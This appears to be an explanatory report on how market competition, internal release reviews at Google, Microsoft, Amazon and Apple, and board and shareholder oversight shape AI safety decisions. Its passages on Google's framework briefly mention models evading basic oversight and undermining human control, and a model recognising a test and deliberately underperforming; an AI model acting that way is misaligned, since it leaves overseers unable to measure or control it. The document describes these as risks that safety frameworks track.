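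The irrelevance result also fails for highly ethical companies and for non-profits, because they have to cover their costs. Suppose either version of a product costs $10 to make, and customers value the careless version at $3 more. When competition pushes the careless seller's price down to about $10, the careful seller has to charge about $7 to keep its customers and loses about $3 a unit. Its managers might gladly accept the loss, but they cannot sustain it without generous donors or investors. As competition becomes very intense, every seller ends up about as careful as the least scrupulous for-profit company. This happens even in a market of only non-profits once a single for-profit company enters.

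There is some evidence on each side of the model. Dewatripont and Tirole cite an experiment by Bartling and colleagues in which sellers chose both a price and whether to offer a polluting product. More competition did not make them care less about the people affected by the pollution. In an experiment by Falk and colleagues, participants could give up €10 to save a mouse. Many more kept the money when the mouse would survive only if seven other people also gave up theirs. These participants could not adjust a price, so the excuse that somebody else would do the harm anyway became more powerful. The exception for non-profits fits research by Arnould and colleagues on American hospitals. Competition from for-profit hospitals led non-profit ones to give more weight to financial results when paying and replacing managers.

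Governance does matter in the model. A manager whose concern for others is α and who receives a share ξ of the profit behaves like an owner whose concern is α/ξ, so halving the share has the same effect as doubling the manager's concern for others. Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that governments worried about ethics should weaken the pursuit of profit inside companies, for example through the choice of directors or legal form, rather than weaken competition between them.

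### How amoral drift works

The amoral drift that Hart and Zingales describe can make a company behave badly even if nearly all its shareholders would vote against doing so. In a hypothetical example, a company's shares are worth $50 each while it behaves well. A bidder offers $60 a share, planning to switch to a harmful policy that would make the shares worth slightly more than that. The takeover would gain shareholders $10 a share and do $30 a share of harm to everyone else.

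Suppose every shareholder gives harm to others a weight of 0.5. In a vote on the bid, each would reason that their vote matters only if it decides the result, so they would compare a gain of $10 a share with a weighted harm of 0.5 × $30, or $15, and vote no. Any shareholder with a weight above one third would also vote no.

In a takeover, however, shareholders decide separately whether to sell. The bidder promises to buy every share on offer, and announces that anyone who holds out will be forced to accept $55 if the bid succeeds. A shareholder whose own decision does not change the outcome then faces these values per share:

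| | Sell | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| The bid succeeds | $60 | $55 |
| The bid fails | $60 | $50 |

Selling pays more either way. A shareholder's conscience matters only if their decision might change the result. Someone with 100 shares and a one in 10,000 chance of changing it would count the harm as 0.5 × $3,000 ÷ 10,000, or 15 cents. Selling brings in at least $500 more than keeping the shares, so everybody sells, and the company adopts a policy they would all have voted against.

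A rich shareholder with a conscience cannot easily reverse the process by buying the harmful company. Its shareholders will not sell for less than about $60 a share, and the shares fall to $50 once the new owner cleans the company up. Hart and Zingales assume that the owner gets no lasting satisfaction from the good deed, so the purchase just loses the owner about $10 a share. Some philanthropists do get such satisfaction, but few could afford to buy a giant technology company.

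Hart and Zingales acknowledge that takeovers like this one are now rare in the United States. Courts have made it very hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and poison pills in effect make a bidder win a vote first. They think drift can continue anyway because many directors believe the law requires them to maximize the share price, a belief Hart and Zingales consider mistaken. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, extends the idea to AI start-ups, where employees and suppliers with a stake in future profits may also contribute to drift.

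Dual-class shares can keep such bidders out, but they protect the founders' priorities, which may not include safety. Shareholders do not always favor profit. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), Hart and Zingales report that some had begun pressing companies to take environmental and social measures that might lower the companies' market value.

### Opposing predictions for AI

If Shleifer is right, a dominant company should be more careful with AI than one fighting to survive. It can delay a launch without going bankrupt and pay for tests that bring in no revenue. Google's search business shows how much slack such a company can have. But nothing compels managers to spend it on safety. In Giroud and Mueller's study, slack went into wages and overheads. Today managers can spend it on data centers, which may speed up the development of AI they have not made safe.

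*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model of AI developers that also supports having fewer competitors. Each developer gains from reaching very advanced AI early but bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed adds, and each races harder as more developers join. In the model, with three developers, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A shared limit on research would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

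These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the model so that developers would race at the assumed speed. The more useful result is that when one developer slows down alone, its competitors slow down too, but only part of the way, so the world gets only part of the safety that a common limit would bring. This is less bleak than the claim that somebody else will always do the harm anyway, but a careful company still makes a sacrifice whose benefit its competitors partly undo.

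*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about a different kind of harm. In its model, one developer supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Each agency bears the cost of its own chatbot's mistakes, so a safer chatbot lowers its costs and helps it win business from the others. Competition therefore leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize their combined profits. The developer may spend too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. The model excludes catastrophic risks, so it does not contradict Gan's. Competition may well make companies more careful about mistakes they pay for themselves and less careful about harm to third parties.

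To test this, researchers would have to record the two kinds of harm separately. A company facing a new competitor might improve its protection against data leaks while cutting its tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and a single safety score would not show both changes. Useful measures include the time between finishing a model and releasing it, the share of computing power used for safety work, and the number of launches that managers delayed because of a test result. Spending alone is a poor measure because a safety department can grow without stopping a launch.

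Researchers could adapt Giroud and Mueller's method of comparing changes to AI. When a strong competitor appears, they could compare changes in testing between products that face it and products at the same company that do not. If competition makes companies less careful about outsiders, testing should shrink mainly in the exposed products. Google's conduct before and after ChatGPT is the obvious case to study, but one company's history is not enough to separate the effect of competition from that of better models or new managers.

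If the conditions in Dewatripont and Tirole's model hold, a company's care should change little when a competitor arrives, but should change when the company gets a new chief executive or ties managers' pay more closely to profit. The argument from slack would gain support if dominant companies kept up expensive tests for years without pressure from customers or regulators, and cut them when their profits came under threat. If they never ran such tests even when they were most secure, lack of money was not the reason.

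## Who inside these companies decides whether an AI system is released?

At Google, the Launch Review forum approves the release of new AI models. This committee belongs to Google DeepMind, the division that builds the models. Google separately reviews the many products that use them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). A model can therefore pass one review before outside developers get it and another before it carries out tasks for people in the Chrome browser.

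Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. According to Google, the council makes recommendations to the board and management about the long-term risks and opportunities of such systems. Its members have considerable power in their other roles, but Google does not mention the council voting on individual launches.

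### Google's critical and tracked levels

Google's reviewers assess severe risks using the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", which Google sets by working out how a model could contribute to severe harm and what minimum abilities it would need. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google has also set critical levels for cyberattacks, manipulating people's beliefs and behaviour, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the highest research level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

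In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. It set one for the same kinds of weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the stealth level when it is good enough at understanding its circumstances and evading basic oversight that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it runs tests it calls early warning evaluations. Each critical level has an alert threshold slightly below it, to catch models that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model has reached no tracked or critical level, Google treats its risk as acceptable. Otherwise, staff add safeguards, such as monitoring users or training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and assess the remaining risk. If the model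 has reached a critical level, they must also write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the model is safe enough for its intended use. Google then releases the model only if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable.

Google does not identify that function, though the Launch Review forum is the obvious candidate. Google also does not name the team that writes the safety case. A researcher at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the tracked levels in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but criticised Google for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree. Google DeepMind had promised earlier, in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), that an "appropriate corporate governance body" would review safety cases, but it did not name that body either.

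A model may be dangerous before any customer uses it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) therefore extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research. Version 3.1 of the framework also requires approval for high-risk uses inside Google. Further development requires adequate security against theft but not this approval, so Google can keep training a model that it considers too dangerous to release.

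### Gemini from test to launch

Google made part of its release process for Gemini 3 public by publishing the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) when it launched the model. At the time, the framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and manipulation, and took a more exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google ran its own tests, gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google then judged the model safe to deploy.

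Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a summary of Google's own documentation. Under the current rules, Google must then analyse how near the model is to the critical level and prepare a response plan, which will usually include more safeguards. But if Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and its risk is acceptable, the plan may instead move the alert threshold. This can be sensible if the threshold was set much too low, but the people who move it work for the company that wants to launch the model. A model below the critical level also needs no safety case, so how Google interprets a result near that level can determine whether one is required.

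A company can rely on its assessment of a larger model when releasing a smaller one. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google referred back to its evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. Specialists from outside the development team still attacked the model to find its failures (red teaming). Expert teams also set child safety thresholds that the model had to meet before launch. These thresholds are closer to an ordinary pass mark than to the broad judgement about acceptable risk that Google applies to weapons or cyberattacks.

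Google released its next-generation model, Gemini 4 Argon, in stages. It unveiled the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on September 30, 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a public account of the safety work, followed two weeks later. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent testing by outsiders, a trusted-access programme, and the possibility that a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Google may skip the full assessment before a small, private release if its governance function accepts the risk, but this does not mean it did so with Argon.

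*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes an even stronger model that Google introduced on October 28. A new frontier model always needs a full assessment before general release, but a new version of an existing model needs one only if Google thinks its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. Google counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. This classification can determine how much testing a model gets when releases are four weeks apart.

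Outsiders can follow much of the testing, at least when Google publishes its reports on time, which it failed to do for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune (2025). The approval itself is private, and although Google names the Launch Review forum, its description of the forum doesn't include the members or voting rules.

### Microsoft's executive decision

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives the final decision on release to the Executive Officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, "or their delegates".

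Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with general tests of skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs these tests during and after initial training, after later refinement and again before release. Models that show frontier abilities go on to a deeper assessment, in which testers try to draw out everything the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools. They then rate its danger as low, medium, high or critical. For biological weapons, a model rates medium if it gives someone with a PhD in a related field some help with a known threat, and high if it gives meaningful help to someone with only a general science education.

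Microsoft may release a model rated high or critical risk only after safeguards have lowered its risk to medium or low. If it can't reduce a risk enough, it promises to pause both deployment and development, which goes further than Google's rule. In February 2026 it added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks. But it is still working out how to test for them and how much risk to accept, so it hasn't published the level at which either would delay a release.

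The executives receive the ratings from before and after the safeguards, with a recommendation that must make the case that the risk is low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release the model securely. The executives must also judge whether staff tried in good faith to discover the model's full abilities. This requirement is useful because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

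Experts independent of the development team decide whether to bring in outside evaluators. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft has also agreed to work with government testing institutes in the United States and Britain. SecurityBrief Asia reports similar work with institutes in Australia and Singapore and a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities. These arrangements give Microsoft more information, but the executives still decide whether to release a system.

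### Amazon and Apple

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and promised to revisit it at least once a year. That version still appears to be current. It sets three thresholds. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It crosses the cyber threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. It crosses the third if it could fully automate the development of dangerous AI.

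Amazon first tests a model's maximum capabilities and then whether its safeguards hold. If a model exceeds a threshold, the testers send a report to the senior vice president whose team developed it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards, and they review a second report before making what Amazon calls a "go/no-go decision". If a model stays below every threshold, Amazon considers the results in its ordinary launch process.

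Amazon published its evaluation of Nova Premier, once its most capable model, in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. According to Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company brought in Nemesys Insights, a specialist firm, to assess weapons risks and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to assess automated AI research. Amazon later applied the same framework to Nova 2 Lite.

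These rules cover only models that Amazon develops itself, and Amazon has scaled that work back. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* lists Nova 2 Lite and a few other products among those still in development. The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others that customers rent through Bedrock go through their own developers' procedures. Similarly, Microsoft's framework applies to another developer's model only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Microsoft can sell access to Claude without this process, although Microsoft's broader AI rules still apply.

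Apple has published no equivalent framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including the other three companies but not Apple. When Apple described its own models in 2024, it set out four principles for responsible AI, including protecting privacy and designing with care. The principles include no threshold at which Apple would hold back a feature and no named decision-maker.

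### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence", a structure the Institute of Internal Auditors popularised in 2013. The first line is the part of the business that creates the risks and has to manage them, which in this case is the team that builds the AI model. The second consists of risk, security and compliance specialists who set rules and challenge the first line's judgements. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. Auditors should report to the board of directors so that the managers they criticise can't suppress their findings.

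Review by specialists and auditors adds little if they rely on the same evidence as the development team. Suppose each of the three groups would miss a dangerous ability one time in ten. If they check independently, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if the specialists and auditors only read the development team's test report, all three will miss the ability whenever the report omits it, which is one time in ten.

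Microsoft comes closest to the full model on paper. It has a Chief Responsible AI Officer and experts who are independent of the developers, and its framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight. Employees can also report concerns anonymously. Google has specialist red teams outside the development team, along with legal, compliance and safety reviews, but its framework does not mention internal audit. Amazon has a central Responsible AI Governance team that works with similar teams across the company, but its framework does not mention internal audit either. Large listed companies generally have internal auditors, so Google's and Amazon's may well examine AI releases even though the frameworks don't mention it.

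### What an ethics board can do

An ethics board advises or monitors a company's leaders on ethical questions. Its founders have to decide what powers it has, who sits on it and how independent it is.

Most such boards can only advise. Microsoft's Aether committee, for example, advises senior leaders on AI. Google DeepMind once described a Responsibility and Safety Council that recommended whether projects should go ahead, but Google's 2026 account of its governance forums lists the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council instead. Advice can work when managers want it, but managers can also act without it. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the eleven members resigned.

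A company can give a board binding powers by contract, which is easiest if the board is a separate legal entity. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board through a trust and appoints the trustees, who appoint the board's members. This arrangement makes the board only partly independent of Meta.

Employees who sit on a review board understand the technology and can see confidential test results, but they depend on the company for their careers. Outsiders are freer to object, but they need access, time and technical help to judge a model. They can also cause controversy, as Google found in 2019 when it dissolved an external AI council about a week after announcing it. Google's AGI Futures Council draws on managers and directors, so it has good access to information but little independence. Microsoft tried another arrangement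 in 2023, a joint safety board with OpenAI that reviewed frontier models before release, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*.

The table compares the arrangements that the four companies have made public.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current framework | Version 3.1, April 2026 | February 2026 | February 2025 | None published |
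| Who tests | Internal specialists and outside evaluators | Internal testers, and outside evaluators if independent staff choose | Internal testers, contractors and outside specialists | No published procedure for severe risks |
| Who argues that the model is safe | Unnamed staff, with a safety case at critical levels | Unnamed staff, in a written recommendation | Staff, in a plan for safeguards and a report on how well they work | Not stated |
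| Who approves or refuses | Launch Review forum, and an unnamed "governance function" for severe risks | Executive Officers or their delegates | Senior leadership | Not stated |
| Who outside is told | The public, and government in some cases of unmitigated risk | The public, and regulators where the law requires | The public, at launch | No published rule |
| Specialists outside the development team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
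| Internal audit of the framework | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | No framework to audit |
| Ethics board | Advisory council of managers and directors | Advisory internal committee | None described | None described |

### Can reviewers stop a launch?

All three frameworks give someone the authority to refuse a release, but that person usually works in the same hierarchy as the people who want to release the model. Google's forum is part of the division that builds the models. At Amazon, the executive whose team built the model is among the first to hear that it may be dangerous. Microsoft separates the roles better because its decision-makers run AI governance, but they are still company executives and can delegate the decision. One advantage of giving the decision to senior executives is that they have the power to stop a launch.

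An honest executive loyal to shareholders can also approve a release that is bad for the public, since harm to outsiders may cost the company little. Microsoft requires a model's benefits to outweigh its remaining risk but does not specify whose benefits count. Better auditing can expose managers who hide a danger, but it does not make the company pay for the harm.

Competitors' products also influence the decision. When Google judges whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can already do. If a competitor's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own adds little risk. Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to existing tools, and Amazon includes a similar comparison in its weapons and cyber thresholds. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding information that anyone can find elsewhere protects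 nobody. But it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others. If that developer later fixes or withdraws its model, the companies that followed it will still offer the same dangerous help.

The companies can also rewrite the rules. Google has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. In the first, it planned to put deployment on hold if a model reached a threshold before appropriate safeguards were ready. Google now tests whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which leaves more room for judgement. Other changes, such as the tracked levels and stronger protection against insiders who might steal a model, made the rules stricter. Microsoft revised its framework after new rules in the European Union, California and New York, and changed its scope to match them. It must publish material revisions within 30 days of adopting them, but it needs no outside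 approval.

The companies reply that insiders know more and can act faster. Google argues that its own use of its models for AI research is good evidence of what they can do, because nobody else is likely to put much more effort into it. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds on the grounds that the science of testing is young and a rigid rule could soon be wrong. Insiders can also examine an unfinished model without sending it outside the company, and can change a safeguard the same day they find a flaw.

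This is a strong argument for having insiders do most of the testing, but a weaker one for letting them alone decide on release. METR assessed Nova Premier and Apollo Research assessed Gemini 3, so outsiders can evaluate a model if a company gives them access. A company could also require an outside evaluator's consent before releasing a model that has reached a critical level. That might delay the release by some weeks and would mean trusting an outsider with the company's secrets. None of the three frameworks requires such consent, or requires the company to disclose how often its reviewers have refused or delayed a launch.

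## What can directors and shareholders do about AI risk?

The executives who approve AI releases answer to the board of directors. A board can stop any launch or push one through over the objections of the company's own reviewers, and the law gives directors wide freedom to do either. Alphabet and Amazon are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's rules matter most here. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State and Apple in California, but judges in other states often look to Delaware decisions.

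### What directors owe the company

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that a decision was good for the company. A judge will not ask whether the decision was wise unless a shareholder overturns that presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross carelessness. Delaware also lets companies include a charter clause that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have one. At those companies, a shareholder seeking damages from a director with no personal stake in the decision has to prove bad faith.

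Suppose Alphabet's directors hear that a new model is close to Google's critical level for cyberattacks. They spend an afternoon reviewing the evidence and allow the release because a competitor's model is just as capable. If criminals then use the model to shut down hospitals, the directors probably did not breach their duty, even though their decision was terrible.

The same rule would protect a board that delayed the model for six months and gave up billions in revenue. The board could argue that an accident would have hurt the company more in the long run, and a court would almost certainly accept that. Directors get into trouble only if they disown shareholders' interests altogether. In 2010 a Delaware judge struck down a poison pill at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, because the directors who controlled it had adopted the pill to protect a culture of public service rather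 than the company's value. A board that wants to be careful with AI can easily avoid that mistake by explaining how an accident would hurt shareholders.

The oversight duty covers problems that directors fail to notice. It comes from the Caremark case of 1996, in which shareholders sued the directors of a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after employees illegally rewarded doctors for referring patients. Delaware's Supreme Court later settled on two ways directors can breach the duty. They can make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's main legal risks to them, or they can have such a system and knowingly ignore what is reported.

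Shareholders rarely win these cases, but two of the successful ones involved dangerous products. Three people died in 2015 after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries, whose board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Delaware courts let both suits proceed, and the Boeing case settled for $237.5 million.

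An AI company's board may not have the same duty to monitor safety that the boards of Blue Bell and Boeing had. Those companies worked under detailed safety laws, and the oversight duty is mainly about obeying the law. When shareholders sued Citigroup's directors for missing the danger in subprime mortgages, a Delaware judge dismissed the oversight claim in 2009 because directors are not liable for misjudging a business risk. Releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon looks more like Citigroup's case if no statute forbids the release. Even where the duty applies, a mediocre reporting system usually satisfies it, since the test is whether directors tried in good faith. If a law required companies to follow their own safety frameworks, directors who ignored their company's framework would face a much greater risk of liability.

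### Suing on the company's behalf

A shareholder who thinks directors have breached a duty can sue them on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. The shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be pointless because at least half the directors face a serious risk of liability or depend on somebody who does. Alphabet has ten directors, so the shareholder would have to show this for at least five.

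Derivative suits are a poor remedy for harm to outsiders because any money recovered goes to the company. If an AI model did $10 billion of damage to outsiders and cost its developer $1 billion in fines and lost sales, shareholders could claim at most the $1 billion on the company's behalf. The people harmed would have to bring their own cases.

In March 2025, Delaware made these suits harder to prepare. Shareholders normally build an oversight case from internal documents, which they can inspect if they have a proper purpose. The Boeing shareholders obtained hundreds of thousands of pages this way. Under the new law, shareholders can generally get only formal records, such as minutes and the papers that went to the board. A court can order a company to hand over more, mainly if those records do not exist or the shareholder shows a compelling need. If members of Google's Launch Review forum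 argued about an alarming test result and nobody told the board, shareholders would probably never learn of it. Minutes that never mention safety can still help shareholders, as they did in the Blue Bell case.

Shareholders of Alphabet and Meta settled derivative suits in 2025. Alphabet's shareholders had accused its directors of exposing the company to antitrust liability. Alphabet denied wrongdoing but agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance, Reuters reported in June. It also promised a separate board committee for risk and compliance, which the audit committee had overseen. The Meta case concerned users' privacy and went to trial in July, with shareholders seeking about $8 billion. The defendants, including Mark Zuckerberg, settled on the second day. Reuters reported that the settlement was for $190 million, about 2% of the claim.

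Alphabet's settlement is more interesting for AI because it changed how the board works. But both suits followed government cases, against Alphabet over competition law and against Meta over a privacy order. Shareholders worried about a lawful but dangerous AI model would have no such case to build on.

### Which directors watch AI?

Alphabet set up its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), board chair John Hennessy presents the committee as a sign of the board's commitment to robust oversight, but the settlement is a simpler explanation for why Alphabet created it.

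The full board keeps responsibility for AI strategy and risk. The new Risk and Compliance Committee helps oversee the company's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, "including those related to AI, as needed", while the Audit Committee covers finance and the reliability of infrastructure. The Risk and Compliance Committee met once in 2025, while the Audit Committee met thirteen times. The same three directors, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, make up both committees, and all three work in investment or corporate management. Hennessy, a computer scientist, and Frances Arnold, a Nobel-winning chemical engineer, sit on the governance committee instead.

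The committee has strong formal powers. It may investigate whatever it thinks necessary, with access to all of Alphabet's records, facilities and employees. The board and its committees can also hire outside advisers at the company's expense without asking management. The three directors could therefore pay an independent evaluator such as METR to test a model and report to them directly. They would then not have to rely on what executives choose to pass on.

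In Proposal 12 at Alphabet's 2026 meeting, the Shareholder Association for Research & Education, acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, asked the company to add AI and its effects on human rights to the Audit Committee's charter. It complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committee charters in October 2025, five years after adding them. The board replied that AI touches so many risks that broad charters work better, and that every director should be responsible for it. This is a reasonable argument at a company where AI affects nearly everything, but sharing responsibility across the board makes it hard to tell which directors failed in their oversight.

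The proposal mentions that Microsoft has given AI oversight to a board committee. In its 2024 report on responsible AI, Microsoft assigned the job to the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which is separate from the executives who decide on releases. Apple's audit committee has long overseen privacy and data security, but an AI feature can go wrong in other ways too. Amazon's board opposed a 2024 proposal by the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, to create an AI committee, and left the subject with the board and its existing committees.

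### Shareholder proposals and founders' votes

A shareholder proposal is a resolution that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore even one that passes. *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) points out that companies can still feel pressure to take them seriously. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, requires a company to print qualifying proposals in its proxy statement. Someone who has held $2,000 of stock for three years can qualify to submit one.

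Dual-class shares make the reported results misleading. Suppose insiders hold a fraction c of the votes and all oppose a proposal, everybody votes, and the reported support is s. Then

support among outside shareholders = s / (1 − c).

If insiders hold 52% of the votes and all vote against a shareholder proposal, a reported 15% support means that about 31% of the outside votes (0.15/0.48) favored it. The reported figure therefore understates support among outside shareholders.

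Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten and Class C shares carry none. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, mostly through Class B. Class B shares make up 6.9% of the shares but carry 58.9% of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings.

The value of c should be higher than 58.9%, though, because insiders nearly always vote and some outsiders do not. Only 12.37 billion of about 14.2 billion possible votes counted towards the results of the shareholder proposals. If all Class B holders voted, they cast 8.36 billion of those votes, so c is 8.36/12.37, or about 68%. The table shows the results for the equal-voting proposal and five others that concern AI or the use of Google's technology. The last column comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* and assumes that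 every Class B share voted no.

| Subject of the proposal | Filed by | Reported support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | NorthStar and Mercy Investment | 31.10% | 95.9% |
| Oversight of data used for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| AI-generated misinformation | Vancity | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Data governance and government misuse (Proposal 11) | Zevin Asset Management | 6.01% | 18.5% |
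| AI in the Audit Committee's charter (Proposal 12) | Shareholder Association for Research & Education | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Water use in AI development | Inspire Investing | 1.50% | 4.6% |

The estimates are upper limits, because outside support was lower if some Class B holders voted yes or didn't vote. For Proposal 11, counting only Page's and Brin's shares as insider votes gives about 15% instead of 18.5%.

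Outside shareholders could not have passed any of these proposals against the Class B votes. If every other vote had been in favor, the reported support would have been only about 32%. The proposal for one vote per share came very close to that maximum.

The founders' votes can also keep a proposal off later ballots. Under rule 14a-8, a company may leave out a proposal on a subject that shareholders have voted on recently if the latest vote was below 5% after one vote, 15% after two or 25% after three or more. At Alphabet, reaching these minimums takes about 15%, 46% and 77% of outside votes, respectively. Alphabet could therefore leave out another version of Proposal 12 next year. The proposal on AI data also fell short, since it received 12.21% on its second vote and needed 15%, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats it as eligible to return.

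### The campaign over government use of Google's AI

Proposal 11 was the best-publicised attempt by shareholders to question how Alphabet's customers use its AI. In it, Zevin Asset Management asked for a report on whether gaps in the company's policies and oversight could let governments use its products for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. Its main example was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Zevin suspected the contract limited Google's ability to enforce its acceptable-use rules. Google had also dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons and made a deal with the Pentagon.

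Zevin led a coalition of more than 40 investors with $1.15 trillion under management, according to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026). The coalition directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, then announced that it would also vote for the proposal.

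The investors wanted to know whether Google can see what a government does with its tools after the sale and whether it would step in if it found abuse. Some gave commercial reasons for asking. Joshua Brockwell of Azzad Asset Management, a member of the coalition, told Nolan that students were pledging not to work for Alphabet, which could make it harder to hire the best people. Investors often present ethical concerns as financial ones, partly because many of them have a duty to earn returns for clients.

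Alphabet's board called the report duplicative. It pointed to privacy reviews during product development, security audits, a risk council for Google Cloud and regular figures on government requests for user data. Google Cloud may not use customers' data for its own purposes, and the Risk and Compliance Committee oversees the legal and reputational risks. Most of these measures don't address the investors' question. For example, the limit on Google's use of customer data does not prevent a government customer from using Google's AI to track people. The risk council might examine such uses, but the board did not explain what happens when the council finds one.

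Alphabet's shareholders voted on the proposal on June 5, 2026. The company's filing six days later recorded about 744 million votes for it and 11.6 billion against. The coalition had expected to lose, and although the proposal won only 6% of the vote, the yes votes came to more than a hundred times the coalition's own holdings. The founders made defeat certain, but the proposal would also have failed with one vote per share, because more than four-fifths of the votes outside Class B did not support it.

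None of the ten shareholder proposals on the ballot addressed when Google should hold back a dangerous model. The AI proposals dealt with data, misinformation, water and the board's duties. Investors can connect most of these subjects to a lawsuit or a bill. A remote chance of catastrophe is harder to turn into a resolution that fund managers will support, and the people who understand Google's tests well enough to write one mostly work for Google or its competitors.

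### Apple, Microsoft and Amazon

Apple, Microsoft and Amazon have no shares that carry ten votes each, so their results need no correction for unequal voting power. In February 2024, an AFL-CIO proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose its ethical guidelines won 37.5% of the vote. In December 2024, about 36% of votes at Microsoft supported a request by the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, for a report on how the company obtains data to train AI. The AFL-CIO's proposal for an AI committee at Amazon won just under 10% in May 2024.

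The Microsoft result is close to the estimated 37.6% of outside votes that the same group's proposal won at Alphabet, where the reported figure was 12.21%. The proposals were not identical and the votes were eighteen months apart, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that outside investors at the two companies have similar views, a similarity that Alphabet's share structure hides. Shareholders also seem more willing to ask for information than to tell a board how to organise itself. At both Alphabet and Amazon, proposals for new duties or committees won much less support than requests for reports about data.

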